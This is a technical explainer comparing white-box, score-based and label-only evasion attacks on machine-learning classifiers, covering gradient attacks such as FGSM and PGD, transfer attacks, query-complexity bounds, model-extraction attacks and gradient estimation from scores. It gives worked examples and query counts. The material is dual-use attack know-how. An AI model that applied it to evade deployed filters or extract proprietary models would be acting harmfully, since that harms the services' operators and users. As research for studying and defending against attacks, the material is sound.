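# Why white-box evasion usually beats black-box evasion, and how score-based and label-only attacks compare

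## What the attacker can see: gradients, scores or labels

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model misclassifies it. The models discussed here are classifiers, which assign an image, an email or a program file to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "not spam". The altered input is called an adversarial example. In image recognition the alteration is often too slight for a person to notice, but it can be visible. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers, and face recognition systems with printed spectacle frames. Evasion differs from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself.

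An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate how each pixel of an image affects the answer. One who reaches the model through a website sees only what the website returns, which may be a list of numerical scores or a single label. Anyone deciding whether to publish a model, offer it with scores, or offer it with labels alone needs to know how much these differences in access affect an attack's chance of success.

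Research on evasion is older than the current generation of neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, traces it back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. Around 2004, Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek, showed that linear spam filters, which add up weighted features of a message, have adversarial examples. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) also dates the field to 2004, and treats the common belief that it began in 2014 as a misconception. In 2013, Biggio's group and Szegedy's group independently used gradients to construct adversarial examples, and Szegedy's group did so for deep image classifiers. Both groups needed full access to the model. Attacks that need less access followed within a few years. Chen and colleagues attacked deep networks through their numerical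 scores in 2017, and Brendel and colleagues did it through the predicted label alone in 2018.

### Goals, budgets and measures

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model returns any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model returns the wrong class the attacker chose, which is harder because every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not vice versa. The distinction matters most when there are many similar classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that an untargeted attack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, may only make a model confuse two breeds of sled dog. They therefore also tried to push each image into the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

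The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every colour value in an ordinary digital image to move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing one hundred pixel values by 0.01 each and changing one by 0.1 both have an ℓ2 size of 0.1, but the second change is ten times larger under ℓ∞. Both norms are stand-ins for whether the input still looks or works the same, which is what people care about.

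A classifier normally computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest. Most networks convert the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the correct class scores 2.1 and the next highest class scores 1.4, the margin is 0.7, and the classifier gets the input wrong once the margin falls below zero. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. An untargeted attacker must therefore push the margin below zero without moving the input further than ε.

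Experiments often measure an attack's outcome by its success rate or by the model's robust accuracy. The success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors within its budgets. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 600 of those, the success rate is 67% and robust accuracy is 30%. For targeted attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) instead divides the number of successes by the number of all test images, including those the model already got wrong.

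Some attacks fix ε and search for an error within it. Others search for the smallest change that produces an error, and the experimenter then counts how many of those changes fall below ε. A success rate means very little without its budget. Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two defences can reverse when ε or the number of attack steps changes, so they recommend plotting results over a range of budgets.

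Attackers who can only submit inputs are also limited by a query budget, the number of inputs they may send to the target. This budget can come from a rate limit, the wish to avoid suspicion, or the price of queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) calculated that a million queries to one commercial image filter would have cost about $2,400 at the time.

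### Levels of access

The NIST taxonomy sorts attackers by knowledge into white-box, gray-box and black-box. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and works through queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. For example, one might know the architecture but not the parameters (the numbers set by training), while another might know both but not the training data. Only the second can compute exact gradients, which require the architecture and parameters but not the training data. Evasion researchers therefore usually call an attack white-box if the attacker has the parameters.

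A white-box attacker has the fullest level of access. For example, an attacker can download a published image classifier and run it on their own computer, as Kurakin and colleagues did with the pre-trained network Inception v3. Vassilev and colleagues note that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and that researchers study them mainly to test a system against the worst case.

The next attacker can't see the model's parameters but receives the scores of all classes for every query. In 2018 the company Clarifai offered a two-class detector for unsafe images that returned the probability that an image was unsafe. Since the two probabilities sum to one, that number was enough to give the scores of both classes.

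Services with thousands of classes rarely return scores for all of them. Google's Cloud Vision service, in the version that Ilyas and colleagues examined, returned confidence scores for a varying number of top classes, and the scores did not sum to one. They call this the partial-information setting; other papers call it "top-k", where k is the number of classes reported. Even when k = 1, the attacker learns the top class's score as well as its label. The NIST taxonomy has no separate category for this level of access and classes any attack that obtains confidence scores or logits as score-based. Researchers have also neglected the top-k case. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found only one designed explicitly for this level of access.

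A label-only attacker sees only the predicted class, such as the "match" or "no match" returned by a face-recognition lock. NIST calls this setting "decision-based", and many papers say "hard-label". In the strict sense, the attacker sees a single label, but Ilyas and colleagues use "label-only" more broadly, to include a ranked list of several labels without scores, such as the tags a photo application assigns to a picture.

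Finally, some attackers cannot query the target before they attack. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who writes malware to evade a victim's scanner but cannot submit trial versions to that scanner. This attacker can learn only from other models.

### Gradient steps

Most white-box attacks use the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability, and the gradient measures how fast it rises as each input coordinate increases. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the whole gradient with one backward pass through the network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every coordinate by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x,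 y)), where y is the correct class. Only the sign matters because ℓ∞ limits each coordinate separately, so every coordinate can move by the full ε. The step is exact if the model is linear. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so the basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))). The projection Π returns a point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it, which under ℓ∞ is the same as clipping.

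Even the single step of FGSM greatly reduces the accuracy of undefended models. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed rather than for the smallest possible change. Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. One step halved Inception v3's accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, ε = 2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, but increasing ε had almost no further effect until it reached 32. Up to an ε of about 48, the iterated version produced better adversarial images, and its finer changes left the picture recognisable.

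Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD's repeated steps get stuck at one point while an input with much higher loss lies elsewhere within the budget. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. They could not rule out isolated points with higher loss that gradient methods fail to reach, and they tested only a handful of images from two small-image datasets.

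### Transfer attacks

An attacker without the target's parameters can still use gradients through a transfer attack, which means running a white-box attack on a surrogate model that they own and submitting the resulting adversarial example to the target. This can work because separately trained models often make the same mistakes. Szegedy's group had found that an adversarial example for one network frequently fools another with a different architecture or different training data. The surrogate may be a published model or one that the attacker trains on similar data, in which case the attack needs no queries beyond the final submission. The attacker can also use the target to label the surrogate's training data. Papernot (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, generated synthetic inputs, had the target label them, and trained a local network on the answers. (The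 NIST taxonomy describes these as score-based queries, but the attacker in that paper sees only labels.) The surrogate can also be a different kind of model from the target. In the experiments of *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear method, both worked as surrogates for every type of classifier in the study except decision trees. Transfer is never guaranteed, and Ilyas and colleagues observe that it fails especially often in targeted attacks.

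### An example with three coordinates

A classifier small enough to check by hand makes the levels of access concrete. It has two classes and three input coordinates, and the margin of the correct class is

f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.5.

At the input x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), f(x) = 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the model classifies the input correctly. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.2 in either direction (an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.2), with no other limits on the coordinates. The attack succeeds if f drops below zero.

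A white-box attacker can read the gradient of f, which is (3, −2, 1) at every point. To lower the margin, they reduce x₁ and x₃ and raise x₂, each by the full 0.2. The new input is (0.3, 0.4, −0.1). The margin falls by 0.2 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 1.2, to −0.5, so the model misclassifies the input. Because the model is linear, this single step lowers the margin as far as the budget allows.

The same sum shows why large inputs are so vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that for a linear model with n coordinates and weights of average magnitude m, the best ℓ∞ perturbation shifts the score by ε·m·n, which here is 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 1.2. The shift grows with n even though the budget per coordinate stays the same, so an image with many thousands of pixel values can change class without any single value changing visibly.

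The attacker's best move depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, the attacker moves every coordinate by the same amount, and the smallest budget that reaches the decision boundary is 0.7 / 6, or about 0.117 per coordinate. Under ℓ2, the attacker moves each coordinate in proportion to its weight, and the distance to the boundary is 0.7 / √14, or about 0.187.

An attacker who does not know the weights could try the eight corners of the permitted box, where each coordinate moves by exactly 0.2, either up (+) or down (−).

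| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Change in f | New f | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | + | − | −1.2 | −0.5 | wrong |
| − | + | + | −0.8 | −0.1 | wrong |
| − | − | − | −0.4 | 0.3 | correct |
| − | − | + | 0 | 0.7 | correct |
| + | + | − | 0 | 0.7 | correct |
| + | + | + | +0.4 | 1.1 | correct |
| + | − | − | +0.8 | 1.5 | correct |
| + | − | + | +1.2 | 1.9 | correct |

Of the eight patterns, only the two that lower x₁ and raise x₂ flip the class, and they do so whichever way x₃ moves. The other six leave the label unchanged, although their scores range from 0.3 to 1.9.

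## The argument from greater access, and how many queries close the gap

In the three-coordinate example, an attacker who knew the weights did not have to search through the corners. For any classifier, more access is at least as good for the attacker as less.

An attacker who sees scores can carry out any label-only attack, because the class with the highest score is the label that a label-only attacker would receive. By ignoring the other scores, they can make the same queries, submit the same altered input and succeed in the same cases. An attacker who holds the parameters can likewise carry out any score-based attack, because the parameters determine the scores of every input. This attacker computes the scores on their own machine, so a query budget does not restrict them.

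Let V be the highest success rate that any procedure can reach at a given level of access, with the same perturbation budget throughout. The argument gives

V(labels) ≤ V(scores) ≤ V(parameters).

Top-k access ranks between label-only and full-score access, because an attacker can compute the top k from the full scores and the label from the top k. An attacker who cannot query at all ranks below the label-only attacker, who can always choose not to query.

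The ordering holds only if the attackers are equal in every other respect. We cannot use it to rank a black-box attacker who has the training data against a white-box attacker who has only the parameters, because each knows something the other does not. It also holds only if the white-box attacker knows the whole system. If a service filters images before it classifies them, an attacker who has the parameters but not the filter cannot compute what the service would return.

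### What the ordering leaves open

The argument compares the best possible attacks, which nobody knows for a large neural network. A particular algorithm can make poor use of its access. Suya and colleagues adapted attacks designed for full scores to services that return only the top k scores. Their versions beat earlier attacks at that level of access but did worse than attacks that use only labels. Anyone who sees the top k scores also sees the label, so these attackers could have done better by ignoring the scores. Some black-box attacks even beat white-box attacks on the same model, for example when adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't help find them.

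The argument also doesn't establish how large the gap is, and the "≤" signs allow the three success rates to be equal. All the attackers look for the same inputs, because whether an altered input is an adversarial example depends only on its label. Greater access makes those inputs easier to find, so one way to measure its value is to count the queries an attacker with less access needs to make up for it.

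For the three-coordinate classifier, f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.5, a score-based attacker who sees f can work out all three weights from four queries, one at the starting point and one with each coordinate changed. A label-only attacker can instead measure how far each coordinate must move to change the label. These trial queries can exceed the perturbation budget, which limits only the final input. From the original input, where f is 0.7, the label changes when the attacker lowers x₁ by 0.233, raises x₂ by 0.35 or lowers x₃ by 0.7. The sizes of the weights are inversely proportional to these distances, so their ratio is 3 : 2 : 1, and the directions give the signs. For each coordinate, the attacker needs at most two queries, one unit away on either side, to learn which direction changes the label, and ten more, each halving the remaining interval, to locate the boundary to within about 0.001.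 All three attackers find the same best perturbation, but the label-only attacker needs at most 36 queries, the score-based attacker four and the white-box attacker none.

### Queries as a scale between black-box and white-box

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) treats black-box and white-box access as the two ends of a scale measured in queries. It considers binary classification, with a classifier f that a learning algorithm has trained on a random sample. The adversarial risk, AR(f, ε), is the share of inputs on which an attacker who knows f completely can cause an error by moving the input at most ε in the ℓ2 norm. A query-limited attacker instead requests up to q labels from f, choosing each query based on earlier answers, and then commits to a plan p for moving every possible input by at most ε. AR(f, p) is the share of inputs that f misclassifies after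 the attacker applies p.

The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker achieves

AR(f, p) ≥ ½ · AR(f, ε)

with probability at least 0.99 over the random choice of training sample. If a white-box attacker could cause errors on 60% of inputs, for example, the query-limited attacker has to reach 30%.

This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct label of every input and the learning algorithm, but not the training sample or any random choices made during training. An attacker who also knew those could train an identical classifier and would need no queries. The definition therefore measures how much an attacker who already knows everything about how such classifiers are produced must learn about one particular trained classifier.

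The requirement of a single plan for all inputs follows Papernot's attack, in which the attacker stops querying once they have a surrogate. Many query attacks instead work on one image and keep querying until the model misclassifies it. Głuch and Urbanke mention the number of queries needed for a given input as a separate question, which their bounds do not answer.

### Counting the possible answers

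Their lower bound comes from counting. With q yes-or-no answers there are at most 2^q different sequences of answers. The attacker is deterministic and produces one plan for each sequence, so they can end up with at most 2^q different plans. Now suppose that no single plan works against more than a share π of the classifiers that training might have produced. Together the 2^q plans work against at most a share 2^q · π, and this must be at least 0.99. Therefore

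q ≥ log₂(0.99 / π).

If each plan works against at most one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. So query-limited attacks are hard when training could have produced many different decision boundaries that require different plans. Głuch and Urbanke call such boundaries "high-entropy".

Because of the logarithm, only extreme variety can guarantee a large number of queries. A guarantee of 1,000 queries requires π to be below about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The same counting suggests why scores can be more useful than labels. A 32-bit score can take 2³² values, so q scores could distinguish up to 2^(32q) cases, and the guaranteed minimum would fall by a factor of 32. This is an upper limit on what scores could reveal, and an actual attack may learn much less from them.

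Głuch and Urbanke apply the bound to two artificial tasks. In one, the data lie on two parallel line segments, one for each class, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. Chance gaps between the training points of one class create pockets where the closest point belongs to the other class. An attacker who finds the gaps in one stretch learns almost nothing about the gaps further along, and so has to explore everywhere. The number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to m, the size of the training sample. If the classifier instead had a straight-line boundary on the same data, an attacker could locate two points on the line by repeated halving, however large the training sample.

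In the other task, the classes lie on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier is a quadratic network, which squares the values in its one hidden layer, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The data look the same from every direction, so training is equally likely to produce the ellipsoid in any orientation. Głuch and Urbanke derive a lower bound of order d on the number of queries needed for perturbations of order 1/√d. An ellipsoid has roughly d² parameters, so they expect an attack with about d² queries to succeed, but they do not construct one.

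These theorems are narrower than the general definition. The nearest-neighbour result applies to an attacker who must reach a share 1 − λ of the white-box error with probability 0.9, where λ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the distance between the segments. The bound may not hold for an attacker who needs only half of the white-box error. The order-d result also uses different constants, and its proof replaces the network's real errors with a simpler set, a single randomly rotated cap on one of the spheres. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. Neither task resembles image recognition with a deep network, and "order m" and "order d" leave out constant factors that could be small.

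Another theorem uses a classifier's accuracy to set a minimum number of queries for an attack. It assumes that a newly trained classifier has an ordinary error rate of at most δ, that its probability of being wrong at any given point near the data is at most C·δ, and that a white-box attacker can raise the error rate to η. A black-box attacker then needs at least log₂(η / 3Cδ) queries. For a quadratic network with d = 500, Gilmer and colleagues had estimated from experiments an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, which a white-box attacker could raise to one half with ε of about 0.18. If C is 1, these figures give a minimum of 64 queries. Accuracy therefore provides some protection here, but needing 64 queries would delay few attackers.

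### Evading simple classifiers with few labels

Older research, which began with spam filters, examines when attackers can succeed with few queries, whereas lower bounds establish when they need many. Lowd and Meek posed the problem in 2005. A spammer has one message that the filter blocks and another that it accepts, and can test others by sending them to their own account. Each change to the blocked message carries a penalty, and the spammer wants an accepted version whose total penalty is at most a chosen percentage above the lowest possible. Lowd and Meek called a family of classifiers learnable in this sense if the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They showed how to evade linear classifiers by reconstructing them, much as in the 36-query example.

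Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) found in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that the attacker can skip the reconstruction. Their method covers every classifier whose blocked or accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. These include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour.

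When the set of blocked messages is convex, a spammer can learn about many messages from a few queries. Suppose the cost of a message is the sum of the sizes of the changes to its D features. The messages that cost at most c then form a shape with 2D corners, and at each corner only one feature has changed, either up or down. If the filter blocks all the corners, it also blocks everything between them, so no message that costs c or less gets through. If it accepts a corner, the spammer has found a message that evades the filter at cost c. Either result narrows the range in which the minimum cost can lie.

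Nelson and colleagues choose c as the geometric mean of the current bounds, so each round reduces the ratio between them to its square root. If the bounds start at 1 and 1,000, seven rounds bring them within 10% of each other. With 1,000 features and 2,000 corners, the search takes at most 14,000 queries, each of which returns only "blocked" or "accepted".

Reconstructing a general convex set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, so evading a classifier can take far fewer queries than copying it. But the guarantee depends on the shape of the classifier's regions, and those of deep networks are generally not convex. Nelson and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them, which they acknowledge may not be true of every real system. A spammer, for instance, controls the words of a message but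 may not know how the filter turns them into numbers.

### Recovering the parameters

An attacker can work out the parameters of some neural networks by sending enough queries, and then has white-box access. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, did this using scores. Their method applies to ReLU networks, in which each artificial neuron passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The output of such a network is a linear function of the input within each of many regions, and its slope changes only where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker moves along a line through the input space until the slope changes. They then measure how much it changes in each input direction, which reveals the weights of the neuron that switched, up to a common factor. Once they have the first layer, they can calculate its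 effect and repeat the process on the next.

Carlini and colleagues extracted a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 parameters, using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computing. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003. A smaller but deeper network, with 4,020 parameters, took about 370,000 queries.

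They made six assumptions:

- The attacker knows the architecture.
- The attacker can submit any real-valued input.
- The attacker sees the raw output.
- The model computes in 64-bit arithmetic.
- The model has a single output.
- Every hidden neuron is a ReLU.

They regard only the last as fundamental. Their method also took time that grew exponentially with the number of neurons, because it had to guess which side of each switching point was active. Canales-Martínez and colleagues eliminated this exponential growth in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) and applied their technique to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

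Extracting a model from labels alone is much harder, since the attacker can no longer see the slope of the output. They can still follow the decision boundary, which in a ReLU network is flat except for bends where a neuron switches on or off. In 2025 a group that included Carlini and Shamir published a label-only method whose running time they described as polynomial. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that the running time is not always polynomial. A neuron that is active for almost every input rarely switches, and the chance of observing a switch shrinks exponentially with the depth of the network. They proposed recovering such neurons from their effect on later layers.

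The following year, the same three researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), reported a complete label-only extraction of trained networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They attacked classifiers of handwritten digits and of clothing, each with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 16 neurons. Networks with four hidden layers took about 5.3 billion queries, and those with six took about 106 billion. Nearly all of these queries were used to find bends in the boundary, at roughly 265,000 per bend. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, which does not directly measure agreement on real images.

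Labels never determine the logits completely. As Ito and colleagues point out, every label stays the same if all the logits are multiplied by the same positive number or the same linear function of the input is added to each. This ambiguity does not hinder evasion, because the added function cancels when the attacker subtracts one class's score from another's to get the margin, and the multiplier does not change the direction of the margin's gradient. An accurate copy therefore gives the attacker the right gradient direction for moving an input across the boundary.

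Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, recovered parts of other networks from labels. One was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, which scans an image with the same few filters at every position. Extracting its two convolutional layers took about 2.1 billion label queries. An earlier attack on the same layers, which used raw outputs, had taken about 164 million, so the label attack needed about 13 times as many. The two attacks use different algorithms, and the ratio may change as either improves.

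| Attack | Attacker sees | Network | Recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | score | 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 | all layers | 3 million |
| Carlini and colleagues | score | 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 | all layers | 370,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | label | LeNet-5 | both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | label | 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 16 | all neurons except inactive or almost inactive ones | 5.3 billion |
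| Ito and colleagues | label | 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 16 | all neurons except inactive or almost inactive ones | 106 billion |

All these networks are tiny by current standards. The label-only attack of 2026 also keeps most of the assumptions of 2020: it requires a known architecture, unrestricted inputs, high-precision arithmetic and a fully connected ReLU network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the need for a known architecture. The need for high precision may be harder to remove, because the attacks rely on measuring very small differences. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), existing extraction attacks do not apply to the larger convolutional networks it studies, which compute in 16-bit arithmetic and have layers that do not narrow with depth.

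### What unlimited queries give an attacker

Most attackers have query budgets far below these numbers. Ilyas and colleagues calculated a price of $2,400 per million queries for one commercial image filter. At that price, the 3 million score queries would cost about $7,000, the 5.3 billion label queries about $13 million, and the 106 billion about $250 million.

An attacker may escape these limits if the model runs on their own hardware. Suya and colleagues give the example of an encrypted model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides the parameters from the machine's owner. Time is the only limit on how often the owner can query such a model. At 1,000 queries a second, 5.3 billion queries take about two months and 106 billion take more than three years.

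An attacker with literally unlimited queries learns the label of every possible input and therefore knows every adversarial example. In this sense, Głuch and Urbanke say that black-box access turns into white-box access as the number of queries approaches infinity. No attacker can try every input, since there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. The benefit of a large but finite number of queries depends on the algorithm that uses them, and a service can easily break the conditions that extraction algorithms need. For instance, the extraction attacks query arbitrary real-valued points, but a service that accepts only ordinary image files allows just 256 levels per colour value.

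No number of queries can take an attacker beyond white-box access. Even with a perfect copy of the model, an attacker still has to find an adversarial example, and sometimes none exists. In the task with two line segments, Głuch and Urbanke consider a support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both classes. With enough training data, the boundary runs midway between the segments, and an attacker who can move inputs by only a tenth of the distance between the segments cannot cause any errors. The query complexity is then zero, because the attacker's target, half the white-box error, is also zero.

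## Estimating a gradient from scores

Most score-based attackers estimate the model's gradient by comparing scores. They need the gradient only at the few inputs they pass through on the way to an adversarial example, so they don't try to copy the model.

A white-box attacker can get the same gradient with little computation by using backpropagation. A neural network computes its output layer by layer, and backpropagation applies the chain rule to the layers in reverse. It calculates how sensitive the loss is to each value in the last layer, uses those sensitivities to calculate the ones for the layer before, and continues until it reaches the input. Where the forward pass multiplies a layer's input by a weight matrix, the backward pass multiplies the sensitivities by the transpose of that matrix, which takes the same number of multiplications. The backward pass therefore takes about as much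 computation as the forward pass, and it produces all d partial derivatives at once, even when d is 268,203.

A score query runs only the forward pass. The attacker can combine the returned scores into the margin f(x), but this gives only the function's value at one point. To estimate a slope, they have to compare two points, and this gives the slope in only one direction.

### One coordinate at a time

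The simplest method measures each partial derivative separately. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used the central difference

ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere, and h is a small step, 0.0001 in their experiments. Each coordinate takes two queries, so a full gradient takes 2d. A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values and needs 6,144 queries. Inception v3 takes images of 299×299 pixels, with 268,203 values, and needs 536,406. At the commercial filter's price of $2,400 per million queries, that gradient would cost about $1,290, and an iterative attack may need hundreds of gradients.

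One-sided differences, [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)] / h, reuse the query at x and so need only d + 1 queries, but they are less accurate when the function curves. The three-coordinate classifier, f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.5, is linear, so they are exact and four queries are enough to recover the weights. The attacker first queries (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and gets 0.7. Raising x₁, x₂ or x₃ alone by 0.1 gives 1.0, 0.5 or 0.8, respectively. Dividing the changes in score by 0.1 gives the weights 3, −2 and 1. At the first point, the weighted inputs add up to 1.2 and the score is 0.7, so the constant is −0.5.

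For real images, Chen and colleagues estimated only part of the gradient at a time. Their attack picks 128 coordinates at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their slopes, changes those coordinates, and repeats with another 128. On Inception v3, estimating one full gradient would take as many queries as about 2,000 of these partial updates.

### All coordinates at once

An attacker can also change every coordinate in the same query. Ilyas and colleagues did this with natural evolution strategies (NES), an optimisation method that needs no derivatives. The attacker draws q random directions u₁, …, u_q, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and calculates

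ĝ = (1/q) · Σ {[f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ} · uᵢ.

The expression in braces approximates the slope of f along uᵢ, which equals g · uᵢ, where g is the true gradient. The estimate is a sum of random directions, each weighted by its slope. A direction that points downhill gets a negative weight, which reverses it, so every term has a part that points along g. The parts perpendicular to g have random signs and tend to cancel.

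Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Spall published in 1992. The formula is the same except that every entry of uᵢ is +1 or −1, so each query moves all coordinates by the same amount.

Two SPSA directions are enough to attack the three-coordinate classifier. The slope is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 along (1, 1, 1) and 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 along (1, −1, −1). Averaging 2·(1, 1, 1) and 4·(1, −1, −1) gives an estimated gradient of (3, −1, −1). The true gradient is (3, −2, 1), so the estimate has the wrong sign for the third weight. An attacker who uses it lowers x₁ and raises x₂ and x₃, each by the permitted 0.2. The margin still falls to −0.1, and the model misclassifies the input. With one-sided differences, this takes three queries before the final input, one fewer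 than learning all the weights.

### How well the estimate points

We can measure the quality of an estimate by its cosine with the true gradient g, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. To calculate this for Gaussian directions uᵢ, suppose σ is small enough that each difference gives the exact slope, and let g have length 1. Gaussian directions favour no axis, so we can take g to be the first axis. The slope along uᵢ is then its first entry, aᵢ, and the estimate is ĝ = (1/q) · Σ aᵢuᵢ.

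Its component along g is the average of the aᵢ², which has expected value 1.

Its squared length is (1/q²) times the sum of aᵢaⱼ(uᵢ · uⱼ) over all pairs i and j. When i = j, the term is aᵢ² times the squared length of uᵢ. The first entry contributes E[aᵢ⁴] = 3 and each of the other d − 1 entries contributes 1, which makes d + 2. When i ≠ j, the two directions are independent and the expected value is 1. There are q terms of the first kind and q(q − 1) of the second, so

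E‖ĝ‖² = [q(d + 2) + q(q − 1)] / q² = (q + d + 1) / q.

Dividing the expected component by the square root of the expected squared length gives

cosine ≈ √(q / (q + d + 1)).

This is approximate because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages, but it is close when q is more than a few.

| Directions (q) | Cosine at d = 3,072 | Cosine at d = 268,203 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
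| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Central differences take two queries per direction. The lower half of the middle column matters only in theory, because measuring the slope along each of a small image's 3,072 coordinates already gives the whole gradient.

Making the directions perpendicular to each other helps slightly. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) showed in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* that the expected squared cosine for perpendicular directions is exactly q/d. The improvement matters when q is close to d. At q = d, perpendicular directions recover the gradient completely, while independent Gaussian ones reach a cosine of only about 0.71. For 100 directions in 268,203 dimensions, the difference is negligible. *QEBA* (2020), a paper on label-only attacks, gives a cosine of about 0.02 for 100 directions on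 a 224×224 image, where the formula for scores gives 0.026.

### Why a poor estimate is enough

A gradient estimate with a cosine of 0.02 can still work because its error is nearly all at right angles to the gradient, and moving in those directions leaves the margin unchanged as long as the function is close to linear. A step of length r along an estimate with cosine c lowers the margin by r·c·‖g‖, so at c = 0.02 it achieves 2% of what a perfectly aimed step of the same length would. On a linear model, that is enough to cross the decision boundary if the attacker's ℓ2 budget is more than 50 times the distance to it.

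Taking many steps also improves alignment with the gradient. If the gradient stays roughly the same while the attacker takes 100 steps, each based on 100 new directions, the parts of the steps that lie along the gradient add up and the errors partly cancel. The total movement is then about as well aligned with the gradient as a single estimate from 10,000 directions, with a cosine of 0.19.

Curvature limits how far each step can go. For a function whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and a direction v of length 1, Cheng, Wu and Zhu start from the standard bound

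f(x − ηv) ≤ f(x) − η(g · v) + ½Lη².

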